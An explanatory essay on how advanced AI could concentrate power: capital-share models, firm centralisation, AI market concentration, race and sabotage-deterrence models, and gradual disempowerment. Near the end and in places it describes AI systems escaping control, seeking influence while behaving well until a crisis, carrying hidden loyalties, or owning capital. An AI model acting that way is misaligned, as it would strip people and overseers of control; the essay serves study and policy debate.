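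They concede that taxing capital would slow growth. In a note added in January 2026, they accept that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would avoid that slowdown in a simple model. But ownership would still become ever more concentrated, so anyone worried about political power would need to tax larger fortunes at higher rates.

### Replies from Thompson, Albrecht and Mowshowitz

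The technology analyst Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, doubts that such a world would be a problem. He argues that if machines can do everything, everyone can have everything, so it hardly matters who owns the robots. He also expects new kinds of work to appear, as they did when agriculture went from employing 81% of Americans in 1810 to about 1% two centuries later. Above all, he believes that people will prefer human lovers, podcasters and art, and that this will support an economy in which labour is valuable because humans do it.

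In the model's terms, Thompson assumes the elasticity will stay low for a large enough part of what people buy. That's plausible for live performance and less so for accounting. But the customers would need an income too, and if most of that income came from capital, performers would depend on the tastes of capital owners. Thompson's other objection is more damaging to the essay. He finds it odd that such capable AI would remain under human control and the property law of 2025, and thinks AI beyond human control is more realistic. If he is right, his own promise of plenty for everyone is also in doubt.

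The economist Brian Albrecht accepts that capital's share of income could rise a lot, but in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right* (2026) he argues that this doesn't mean it will reach 100%. Labour's share would vanish only if machines were perfect substitutes for people or capital grew without limit. Capital can grow without limit only if the return on an additional machine always covers its depreciation plus the return savers demand for waiting to spend their money. Albrecht puts the return savers demand at 3–5% a year. He thinks depreciation could reach 30% for advanced AI hardware, because the rapid progress that makes machines good at replacing people also makes last year's machines obsolete.

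In the earlier example, with an elasticity of 2, each extra unit of capital adds at least 0.25 to output, however much capital there already is. If investors need a return of less than 25% a year to cover their costs, they keep adding capital indefinitely and the labour share approaches zero. If they need 33%, they stop at just under 10 units of capital, and labour still receives 24% of income.

In that second case, a tax on capital can hurt the people it is supposed to help. Suppose the government takes half of the return that remains after depreciation, and savers still insist on 3% after tax. The return before tax has to rise to 36%, which happens only if there is less capital. The capital stock shrinks by 47% and the wage falls by 21%. Even if workers received all the tax revenue, they would be about 6% worse off. A global agreement wouldn't prevent this, because savers can escape the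 tax by spending their money instead of investing it. Albrecht admits that savers may not behave so rigidly, but he has found a real conflict in the proposal, because capital becomes harder to tax the more readily it multiplies and moves.

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, says he thinks this analysis misses the point of a world in which capital has already replaced labour. He grants that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but objects that they also assume, without saying so, that humans remain the main owners of capital, that humans can still make sensible decisions when AI outthinks them, and that everyone respects property claims of any size forever. If AI systems can own property, he expects them to end up with nearly all of it, since they would be the best investors. If they can't, he thinks it would be hard for them to do business at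 all.

Mowshowitz is less worried by inequality in itself. He would happily be a thousand times richer in a world where somebody else owned a galaxy. But he takes seriously the fear that the rich turn wealth into power. He also rejects the idea that markets alone would provide for everyone, because a person with neither wages nor capital can't buy even very cheap food. A tiny tax would be enough to support such people in luxury, but only if someone with the power to collect it chose to do so.

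| | Property | Human preferences | Control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trammell and Patel | Lasts for generations, subject to tax | People accept machine-made substitutes | Stays with humans |
| Thompson | Rules would change with abundance | People keep paying for human work | Might not stay with humans |
| Albrecht | Works as it does today | Savers go on demanding a minimum return | Stays with humans |
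| Mowshowitz | May not survive, or may pass to AI | Absolute wealth matters more than rank | Passes to AI by default |

Albrecht mainly describes the decades of transition, while Trammell and Patel describe the eventual outcome, so they disagree less than it seems. Mowshowitz's disagreement is more fundamental, because if AI systems come to own the capital, a model of inequality between human families no longer describes who has power.

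### How decisions could move to headquarters

Ownership also determines who makes decisions inside a company. Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning in 1945 on the grounds that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people and no planner could gather it. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) examines what happens if AI can gather that knowledge.

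The model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as the managers of two cafés in a chain. A manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes, but no contract can specify that effort in advance. How hard she tries depends on the share of profits she expects to negotiate later, which depends on what she could do if negotiations broke down. She could carry on alone if she owned the ovens, but not if headquarters owned them.

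Headquarters has an advantage of its own, which is coordination. Let λ be the factor by which her effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés together, and let α be the fraction of its value that she could obtain without headquarters. Under the model's rule for dividing profits, the part of her incentive that depends on ownership is λ/6 if headquarters owns the ovens and 1/6 + α/2 if she does. Central ownership is therefore better for the business whenever

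λ > 1 + 3α

If α is 0.2, for example, it is enough for coordination to make her effort more than 60% more valuable.

In Hayek's case, the knowledge can't leave the manager's head. The ovens are then useless to headquarters without the manager who knows the customers, so owning both sets brings no gain from coordination. Central ownership only weakens the managers' incentives, so local ownership is always better. AI changes this by turning local knowledge into data that headquarters can copy. A shopkeeper may once have known best which customers liked peppermint ice cream, but a Walmart office in Arkansas can now learn this from sales records. Once the knowledge can move, the condition above applies again.

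Having the data isn't enough if nobody can process it. Suppose there are N cafés and headquarters can handle only C of them at once. With identical cafés, the condition becomes

λ > (N/C) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, a headquarters that can handle 25 cafés needs coordination to multiply the value of effort by 4.8, while one that can handle all 100 needs a factor of only 1.2. AI that processes more information therefore lowers the factor required, even if nothing else about the business changes.

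Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Their earliest example is from the 1980s, when the Mrs. Fields cookie chain used a central computer system to schedule when each shop mixed dough and gave out free samples. Across American retail, the four largest firms' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. The share held by retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017. Other studies cited by Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find that firms investing heavily in information technology grow larger, mainly in sales rather than staff.

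The cookie chain is direct evidence that computers can take decisions away from managers. The retail figures are weaker evidence, since cheap imports or lax merger control could also explain why large chains grew, and a large firm can still let its managers decide. Nearly all of this happened before modern AI. When Anthropic let a language model run a small shop, the model made some absurd choices and lost money, though that was a 2025 model.

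In a comment, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb points out that AI could also decentralize knowledge. In a franchise, much of the expertise in marketing and supply chains is at headquarters, and the local owner follows a manual. With AI, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it. He expects AI to spread quickly, as personal computers and the internet did, if several models compete and regulation allows open ones.

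Goldfarb's example of small sellers on Amazon also shows a weakness in his argument, because they make their decisions on terms that Amazon sets.

People whose knowledge goes into AI systems may also receive little for it. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, note that competition pushes the price of information towards zero because copying it costs almost nothing, so most of the value goes to whoever can gather and use it at scale. They propose that journalists, researchers and other producers negotiate with AI companies as groups. Governments would need to clarify that competition law permits this.

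### Why few companies might make the models

If AI replaces much of human labour, the companies that supply it could sell to the entire economy. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) explains why there might be few of them. Training a leading model costs a great deal, while each use of it costs little. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and $10 a year to run for each customer. A company with 10 million customers has to earn $110 from each to break even in a year, while a company with 100 million customers has to earn only $20 from each.

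Competition can make this worse. If two companies offer nearly identical models, each has a reason to undercut the other until the price approaches the $10 running cost, and then neither recovers the billion it spent. As in the cloud price war, such losses can drive out all but the companies with the most cash. Korinek and Vipra fear that the survivors would then earn monopoly profits, as the winners among digital platforms did.

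How many AI developers survive depends on whether development costs grow faster than the market. Spending on computing power for leading models roughly tripled every year for 15 years. If costs triple each year while revenue only doubles, the number of companies the market can support falls by a third annually. Large technology firms also have an advantage because they own data, chips, cloud services and office software. An intelligence explosion could also turn the leading laboratory's small advantage into one no rival can overcome.

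Several things work against concentration in the AI market. A ChatGPT user gains little from other people using ChatGPT, whereas people join social networks because everyone else is there. Additional user data may improve a model less and less, which lets smaller rivals catch up. Companies can also release open-weight models that anyone can run, and the market may grow as fast as costs do. Recent changes in the market are a reason to be wary of confident forecasts. Korinek and Vipra's first draft, in September 2023, described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly ahead. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had surpassed the original GPT-4, and xAI had entered the top three within 17 months of its founding.

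They suggest that governments could require companies to share data and some research results, set common technical standards so that customers can switch easily, examine partnerships as closely as mergers, and forbid model makers from discriminating between customers, as the law already does for electricity companies. Some of these measures could conflict with safety, because more competition may tempt developers to cut corners and nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once its weights are public.

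### What the models leave out

The two-input model divides income between labour and capital but doesn't show who owns the capital. Ownership can matter more than the division. In the earlier example, the elasticity is 2 and capital grows 100-fold. If there are 100 households with one worker each, and they own equal shares of the capital, each ends up with an income of 30.25 and the fall in the labour share harms nobody.

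Now suppose the households own capital in the same proportions as American households own public shares. By Trammell and Patel's figures, the richest 1% own 54% of those shares and the poorest half own 1%. The income of a household in the poorer half then rises from 0.51 to 3.30, while the richest household's rises from 27.5 to about 1,488. The ratio between the two incomes grows from 54 to 451. Everyone is better off, but the richest 1% of households receive about half of all income.

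None of the models explains how such wealth becomes political control, though Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss this outside their equations. Concentrated industries have more to spend on lobbying, and companies whose AI systems select and summarise the news can influence public debate. People may also invest less in education if it no longer pays, which could weaken democracy in the long run. Korinek and Vipra likewise expect a concentrated AI market to produce an unprecedented accumulation of power, but they model only the market. A government that lives on revenue from AI might also lose its reason to serve its citizens, an argument known as the intelligence curse.

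Trammell and Patel's proposed tax depends on democracy surviving, since otherwise nobody would impose it. They argue that real power can come from the ability to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them, and that ordinary people could keep enough destructive power to demand a say. In a reply beneath the essay, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit finds this unconvincing because biological weapons, their main example, threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. He adds that if citizens could coerce such a state, its rulers would have a strong reason to want fewer citizens.

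## Theories of races between AI blocs and of a single winner

Trammell and Patel feared that a tax haven full of robot factories could outgrow the countries that wanted to tax it. A country or alliance with a lead in AI might dominate all the others. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom thought it more likely than not that the world would eventually form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. He pointed to a long trend towards larger political units, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. The trend is weak evidence, since the number of sovereign states has risen sharply since 1945.

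Bostrom also described a quicker route, in which an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use that lead to stop everyone else from catching up. Better surveillance might then make its rule permanently stable. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage.

### From a small lead to dominance

An intelligence explosion could widen one bloc's lead over its rival. If a bloc that is six months ahead automates its AI research and progress becomes ten times as fast, those six months are worth five years of progress at the old pace. This assumes that automated research doesn't soon run short of ideas or computing power, and that the rival can't copy the results. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a rival who can still steal the leader's models late in an intelligence explosion may never fall far behind. But China, which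 has much less computing capacity than the United States, might not be able to compete even with the same models.

Better AI then has to produce wealth or military strength, which assumes that factories and weapons can be built quickly once they are designed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take the prospect of very rapid change seriously, but report the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production.

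Finally, the other blocs must be unable to resist, and nuclear weapons make this the most doubtful step. Some analysts worry that AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or create an impenetrable missile defence. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. Delaney thinks a plan to jam missile launchers with tiny attack drones would probably leave dozens of warheads ready for retaliation. A bloc could therefore be far richer than its rivals and still be unable to force them to obey.

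The leader must also want to dominate. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which would almost certainly let the leader win a confrontation, from an overwhelming one, which would let it win while losing almost nothing. A leader with only a decisive advantage might prefer to keep trading. Victory might not last either. RAND, a US research organisation, argued in July 2026 that countries that lose the race to advanced AI could pull ahead later if they are better at withstanding the disruption it causes.

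### A race in which safety costs speed

Blocs that believe a small lead could decide everything have a reason to hurry. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how this haste affects safety. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first powerful AI, which works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

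A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The teams don't care who wins if e is 0, and each considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster if e is 1. The number µ measures how much skill matters. When µ is small, cutting corners on safety is the most effective way to win.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the gain is εse/µ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. Gain and cost balance when s = µ/(en). At that point no team has a reason to change its choice (economists call this a Nash equilibrium), and the risk of disaster is

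1 − µ/(en)

This holds when µ is less than en. When skill matters more than that, the teams take full precautions and the risk is zero.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader only needs to worry about the runner-up. Let Δ be the gap in capability between them. To overtake, the runner-up would have to be less safe than the leader by Δ, so it would expect s − Δ from winning and s(1 − e) from losing. It gives up trying when these are equal, which lets the leader choose a safety level of Δ/e. At full enmity, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 10%. The average gap between the top two teams is µ/(n + 1), so for µ up to e the average risk is

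1 − µ/(e(n + 1))

If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take the bigger risks. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), the most capable team wins, and for µ below en − e + 1 the average risk is

1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1))

The following risks of disaster result when µ is 0.5.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
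|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 90% | 92% | 92% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk, and more teams usually raise it. But more teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. With µ at 10 and full enmity, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own.

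Nobody has measured µ or e for real AI projects, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also leaves out sabotage, war and agreements. But it shows why belief in a single winner is itself dangerous. A bloc that expects its rival to take over the world has a high e and will accept more risk of disaster to prevent that.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a race between AI blocs with a nuclear standoff. A nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the probability that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the loss from launching the strike itself. If π is 10%, D is 100 and I is 1, the prize has to exceed 910, and doubling D raises this to 1,810. Fear of retaliation therefore restrains both sides. In the AI race, the point at which a bloc deploys its system doesn't depend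 on how much damage a catastrophe would do, because a bloc that waits is no safer from a catastrophe that its rival might cause.

That conclusion holds only while the rival keeps racing. If each side could be sure the other had stopped, waiting would reduce the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could push countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

### Could one bloc outgrow the rest?

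A bloc might gain a decisive advantage by outgrowing its rivals, without attacking anyone. Suppose two blocs start with equal output, and one grows at 30% a year while the other grows at 10%. After t years, the ratio between their outputs is (1.3/1.1)^t. The faster bloc has about 84% of their combined output after ten years and needs more than 27 years to reach 99%. If the slower bloc copies its rival's technology and matches its growth rate after three years, the faster bloc's share stays at about 62%. The outcome therefore depends on both the size of the growth gap and how long it lasts.

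Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a more extreme case, in which growth itself keeps speeding up. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people, together with robots for physical work. A country could then turn output into more labour, which produces more output. Forethought represents this with the equation

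Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. A country's growth rate is then proportional to its size. Suppose one country starts with 60 units of output and grows at 6% a year, while another starts with 40 and grows at 4%. The larger one has 86% of their joint output after 15 years and 98% after 16 and a half. Two months later the equation reaches infinity, so it can describe only a limited period. Forethought also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

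Trade affects which countries can outgrow the rest of the world, because countries that trade with each other grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the rest could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. A bloc therefore has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else, and the United States and its allies already have that much. Forethought thinks the United States could reach about 70% alone if AI did as much for it as the Industrial Revolution did for Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold.

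Breaking off trade would hurt, since no country can make advanced chips by itself. But if it cut every country's output to a third of its former level, the leader would still produce the majority of the total, and just threatening to break off trade might win it favourable terms.

Copying is a more serious obstacle. Even if American companies had the best AI, most of the world's factories and workers would be elsewhere. An American system might show German workers how to build robots in an existing German factory, and those robots would then build the next generation in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid American companies from making very profitable sales. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only through a concerted effort to block the spread of technology. It considers two ways this might happen. An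 alliance could extend today's export controls on AI chips to keep authoritarian states behind, or a small group could seize power in the leading country and forbid the sales.

Members of an alliance would also have to trust one another. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresee this might refuse to join, although a shared ideology could hold the alliance together.

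A bloc could make a temporary lead in AI permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a bloc that claimed most of the solar system while it was ahead would keep its advantage after the others caught up in technology. It is uncertain whether a bloc could claim a larger share of space than its share of world output, because the others would have strong reasons to object.

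Forethought also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world, which would merge this route with techno-feudalism. A company with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of robots and factories would overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion in nine months if it doubled them every month. If they doubled once a year, as Forethought estimated for the period just after AGI, it would take almost nine years, and the company would probably have lost its monopoly by then. Forethought later judged faster doubling more plausible, but still considers it unlikely that a single company would outgrow the world.

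### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

These calculations leave out how other countries would respond as they fell behind. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before it produced superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy.

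The threat would escalate in stages, from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centres. An obvious trigger is an "intelligence recursion", Hendrycks and colleagues' term for AI systems carrying out AI research with no human involvement. Large data centres are hard to hide or put underground, and the supply chain for AI chips is fragile, so a capable state could do serious damage. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make this standoff more stable by discussing which activities would provoke an attack, agreeing on steps of escalation and letting each other inspect their projects. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds.

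Critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a country that halts its project loses the same thing as one whose project is destroyed, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that even a determined country would have to divert money into protection, and that early, limited attacks would warn it of worse to come. They also doubt that any state would persist at all costs. Their first answer is more convincing, but it shows only that MAIM could slow a race.

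Timing is another problem. David Abecassis argues that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months to years by most projections. Peter Wildeford and Delaney question whether either side could gain a decisive lead, since American and Chinese AI are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could leave the slower side far behind. Both replies can be right only if the recursion is fast enough to create a decisive lead and slow enough for spies to notice. Delaney thinks a recursion lasting months to years would probably meet both conditions.

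Poor information could also lead a country to attack a project that was no threat. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that any race to superintelligence carries this danger, with or without MAIM. That is partly fair, although generals who have prepared strikes on data centres may be more willing to launch them. Another objection is that nobody can say exactly which activity would justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can deter too. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down its power grid.

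MAIM also depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, supports deterrence because it would slow both sides. But it warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might therefore choose not to give projects the strongest cybersecurity. But weak security would also help criminals and terrorists steal the models.

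Delaney estimates about a 25% chance that sabotage or the threat of it slows American AI by at least six months. He multiplies a 70% chance that China expects US-controlled superintelligence to disempower China, a 60% chance that China then attacks effectively, and a 60% chance that the United States then backs down. These numbers are personal judgements, but the whole sequence can be unlikely even if each step is likely.

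### How a race could end

| Outcome | What has to happen | Who would hold power |
|---|---|---|
| One hegemon | A bloc's lead survives copying, sabotage and nuclear deterrence | That bloc's rulers, or its AI if they lose control |
| Lasting standoff | No bloc can pull far ahead, or each can stop the others from doing so | Several blocs, each possibly with a small group in charge |
| War | Fear or miscalculation leads to an attack that escalates | Whoever retains working institutions and weapons |
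| Agreed world authority | Rivals accept inspection and common rules that someone can enforce | A shared institution, on terms set in advance |

States could go to war because they misjudge the balance of power. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides could expect to win. One side might not know that the other had already broken into its military computers. Even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make governments quick to attack. Weaker nuclear states might automate their launch decisions, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

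Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control the newest of the dangers. A state that won the race might impose a hierarchy on the world, but if its superintelligence escaped control, the AI would be at the top. They add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so an American sprint to win the race could provoke China into joining it.

Two RAND proposals would make a lasting standoff safer without threats of sabotage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow progress. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

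The fourth outcome, an agreed world authority, could be a singleton too. Bostrom thought a singleton might arise without a world government, through shared values or through a moral code whose followers favoured each other, giving everyone else a reason to join. He also noted that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, so a catastrophe could make agreement easier. An authority that could reliably stop any country from building superintelligence would need great power. It could allow many different societies to exist, but as with any singleton, nothing outside it could correct its mistakes.

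The choice between these outcomes depends on values as well as probabilities. Delaney observes that people who fear nuclear war above all will want to avoid MAIM. Those who think alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause may accept some risk of war to get one. How much someone values winning also depends on how much worse they think sharing the future with China would be.

### Why a race can centralise power at home

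A government that wants its bloc to stay ahead has a reason to control its own AI companies. It may want to pool their computing power, keep their discoveries secret and forbid sales abroad, as the outgrowth argument requires. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines whether the West should merge its AGI projects.

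The first argument for merging is safety. Western companies would no longer race each other, and there would be fewer projects that could build a misaligned system. The merged project could also have more computing power than any company has now. If that gave it a longer lead over China, it would have time to pause before moving from human-level AI to superintelligence. It might also be easier to protect from theft, because there would be fewer security systems to defend and the government would help.

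Much of this depends on how China responds. It could merge its own projects, try harder to steal the models or even blockade Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. A merged project might also be slow and bureaucratic. If politicians had justified it as a way to beat China, they would find it harder to pause at the crucial moment. Competition also helps safety, because companies scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

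The effect on power at home is easier to predict. A single project would make it easier for a small group to stage a coup. With several projects, outside experts can notice if one company has given its AI hidden loyalties, and each company has to sell its best systems to keep up with the others. A single project would have neither check. It would also work closely with the president, so two centres of power might become one.

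Rules could reduce the danger. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and the law could bar the project from lobbying or buying media companies. But the project would follow these rules only while someone could enforce them, whereas a company with competitors has to serve customers to survive. Forethought's best guess is that merging would be harmful on balance because it would concentrate power, though it is very unsure. Merging would immediately remove independent competitors, and its benefits depend on a lead over China that may never appear.

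### Proposals for international agreement

An international agreement could weaken the case for merging, because a government that expects restraint from its rivals has less reason to demand control at home. The most recent major proposal is the "Manchester Compact", which Andy Burnham plans to seek during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (30 November 2026). The compact has four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. AI should also serve the public, for example in science and medicine, and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before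 the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

These aims address the loss of control more directly than they address the victory of one bloc. A government could satisfy the first three and still use perfectly obedient AI to dominate its rivals. None of the four limits how much computing power a country may use or how far ahead it may get. Independent checks could still help countries reach stricter agreements later if foreign experts were allowed to take part.

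American policy is an obstacle to international control of AI. At the G20 summit in Johannesburg, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global compact on AI, Deccan Herald reported, but the United States had already rejected centralised international control. *The AI Prosperity Compact*, which the G20 issued in North Carolina in September 2026, is mainly about productivity, industry and economic growth.

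A more ambitious idea is for governments to build AGI together. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores how they could do this, and one of its notes includes a draft treaty in plain English. Forethought tentatively considers such a project feasible and desirable, but says the note is unfinished and its details are almost certainly wrong. A joint project could end the race between its members. But the objection to a merged Western project would apply even more strongly, since even fewer outsiders would have the skill to check it.

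Any limit on AI development needs verification, because a country that suspects its rival of cheating has a reason to cheat first. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest technology that confirms where AI chips are, and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous, but its teams have no agreement to enforce. Inspections could make a pause possible if they came with an agreement, but could intensify the race if they only revealed how close the rival was. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that states will accept inspections without a strong reason, and expect the threat of sabotage to provide one.

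## The theory of gradual disempowerment

If an international agreement ended the race between AI blocs, people could still lose control inside every country that signed it, as companies and governments kept replacing staff with AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that enough of these replacements could permanently deprive humanity of influence over its future, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

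### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues apply the word "aligned" to institutions as well as machines. An economy, a state or a culture is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. They think today's institutions are fairly well aligned and that two kinds of control keep them that way. People exercise explicit control when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Implicit control exists without anyone having to plan it, because institutions can't function without people. For example, shops stock coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers can pay because employers need their work.

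Replacing people weakens both kinds of control. Workers lose the leverage that strikes gave them, and an employer without staff has no reason to care whether the local schools are good. Kulveit and colleagues consider implicit control more important. It is also easier to overlook, because every society so far has had it.

| | Explicit control | Implicit control | Whom AI could replace |
|---|---|---|---|
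| Economy | Purchases, strikes, boycotts | Firms need workers and customers | Workers, managers and some buyers |
| State | Votes, consultations, protests | Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials | Officials, soldiers, police and legal staff |
| Culture | Teaching, criticism, moderation | Ideas need people to spread them | Writers, artists, companions and part of the audience |

### Economy, state and culture

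Consumer spending, which comes mostly from wages, makes up about 70% of US national output. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. AI could take over that other work too. A company that has people check every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. Automation can also speed up because a firm that expects AI to do a job soon has little reason to train anyone for it. Wages may give no early warning. In a simplified projection by Kulveit and colleagues, they rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before automation is complete.

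Disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In the relative case, people live well on investments or state payments, but AI systems make more and more of the decisions about what the economy produces. In the absolute case, people struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The absolute case also assumes that somebody buys what these businesses make, because otherwise they couldn't keep outbidding people. The buyers would have to be a few rich owners, or AI systems with money of their own. Kulveit and colleagues expect that some AI systems may effectively own themselves.

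Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research suggesting that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. AI would weaken that motive. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws meant. If AI also made laws much more complicated, citizens couldn't use them without AI of their own.

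In the cultural part of the argument, ideas compete for human attention. Some spread because they help people, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. Even harmful ideas have needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. That limit would weaken if AI systems could create, recommend and consume ideas themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues see an early example in "Sydney", the volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in another company's model. The example shows that a pattern can pass from one AI system to another, but this one spread through people, who posted the conversations because Sydney was entertaining.

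### Why one institution may not rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another only moves the problem from one to the other. If AI takes people's jobs, for example, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But people would then depend on the government for their income, while the government would no longer rely on their taxes. Similarly, a government that protected citizens from manipulative AI content would gain power over what they could read.

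Institutions can also do harm by influencing one another. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape legislation and public attitudes, and companies that profit from automation could do the same. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral begins with culture, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. Its evidence is thin. It treats the claim that recommendation algorithms can shift elections as established, but cites only one work, from 2014.

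The argument about shifted burdens is more persuasive, but it depends on how a government redistributes. Officials can threaten to stop a monthly payment, but they would find it harder to take back shares in AI companies that citizens already own, at least while courts protect property.

### Christiano, Critch and Kasirzadeh

Christiano (2019) described the idea in *What failure looks like*, before it was called gradual disempowerment. He doubted that an AI catastrophe would begin with a surprise attack. Machine learning works by trial and error, so it is best at reaching goals that people can measure quickly. It is easier to persuade voters than to help them work out whom to support, and easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime. An automated police force might therefore reduce complaints by suppressing them. People would correct the first such failures, but as the systems became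 more complex, people would need AI to make the corrections, and that AI would also pursue measurable goals.

Christiano's post also has a more violent second part, in which some AI systems seek influence and behave well only until a crisis lets them stop. He added in the comments that the slow phase might look brief to an onlooker, with a takeover by robots perhaps a year or so later. "Gradual" therefore describes how people lose control, and the whole process could still be fast. Christiano was describing what happens if developers fail to align AI, while Kulveit and colleagues make the stronger claim that people could lose control even if every system does what its operator wants.

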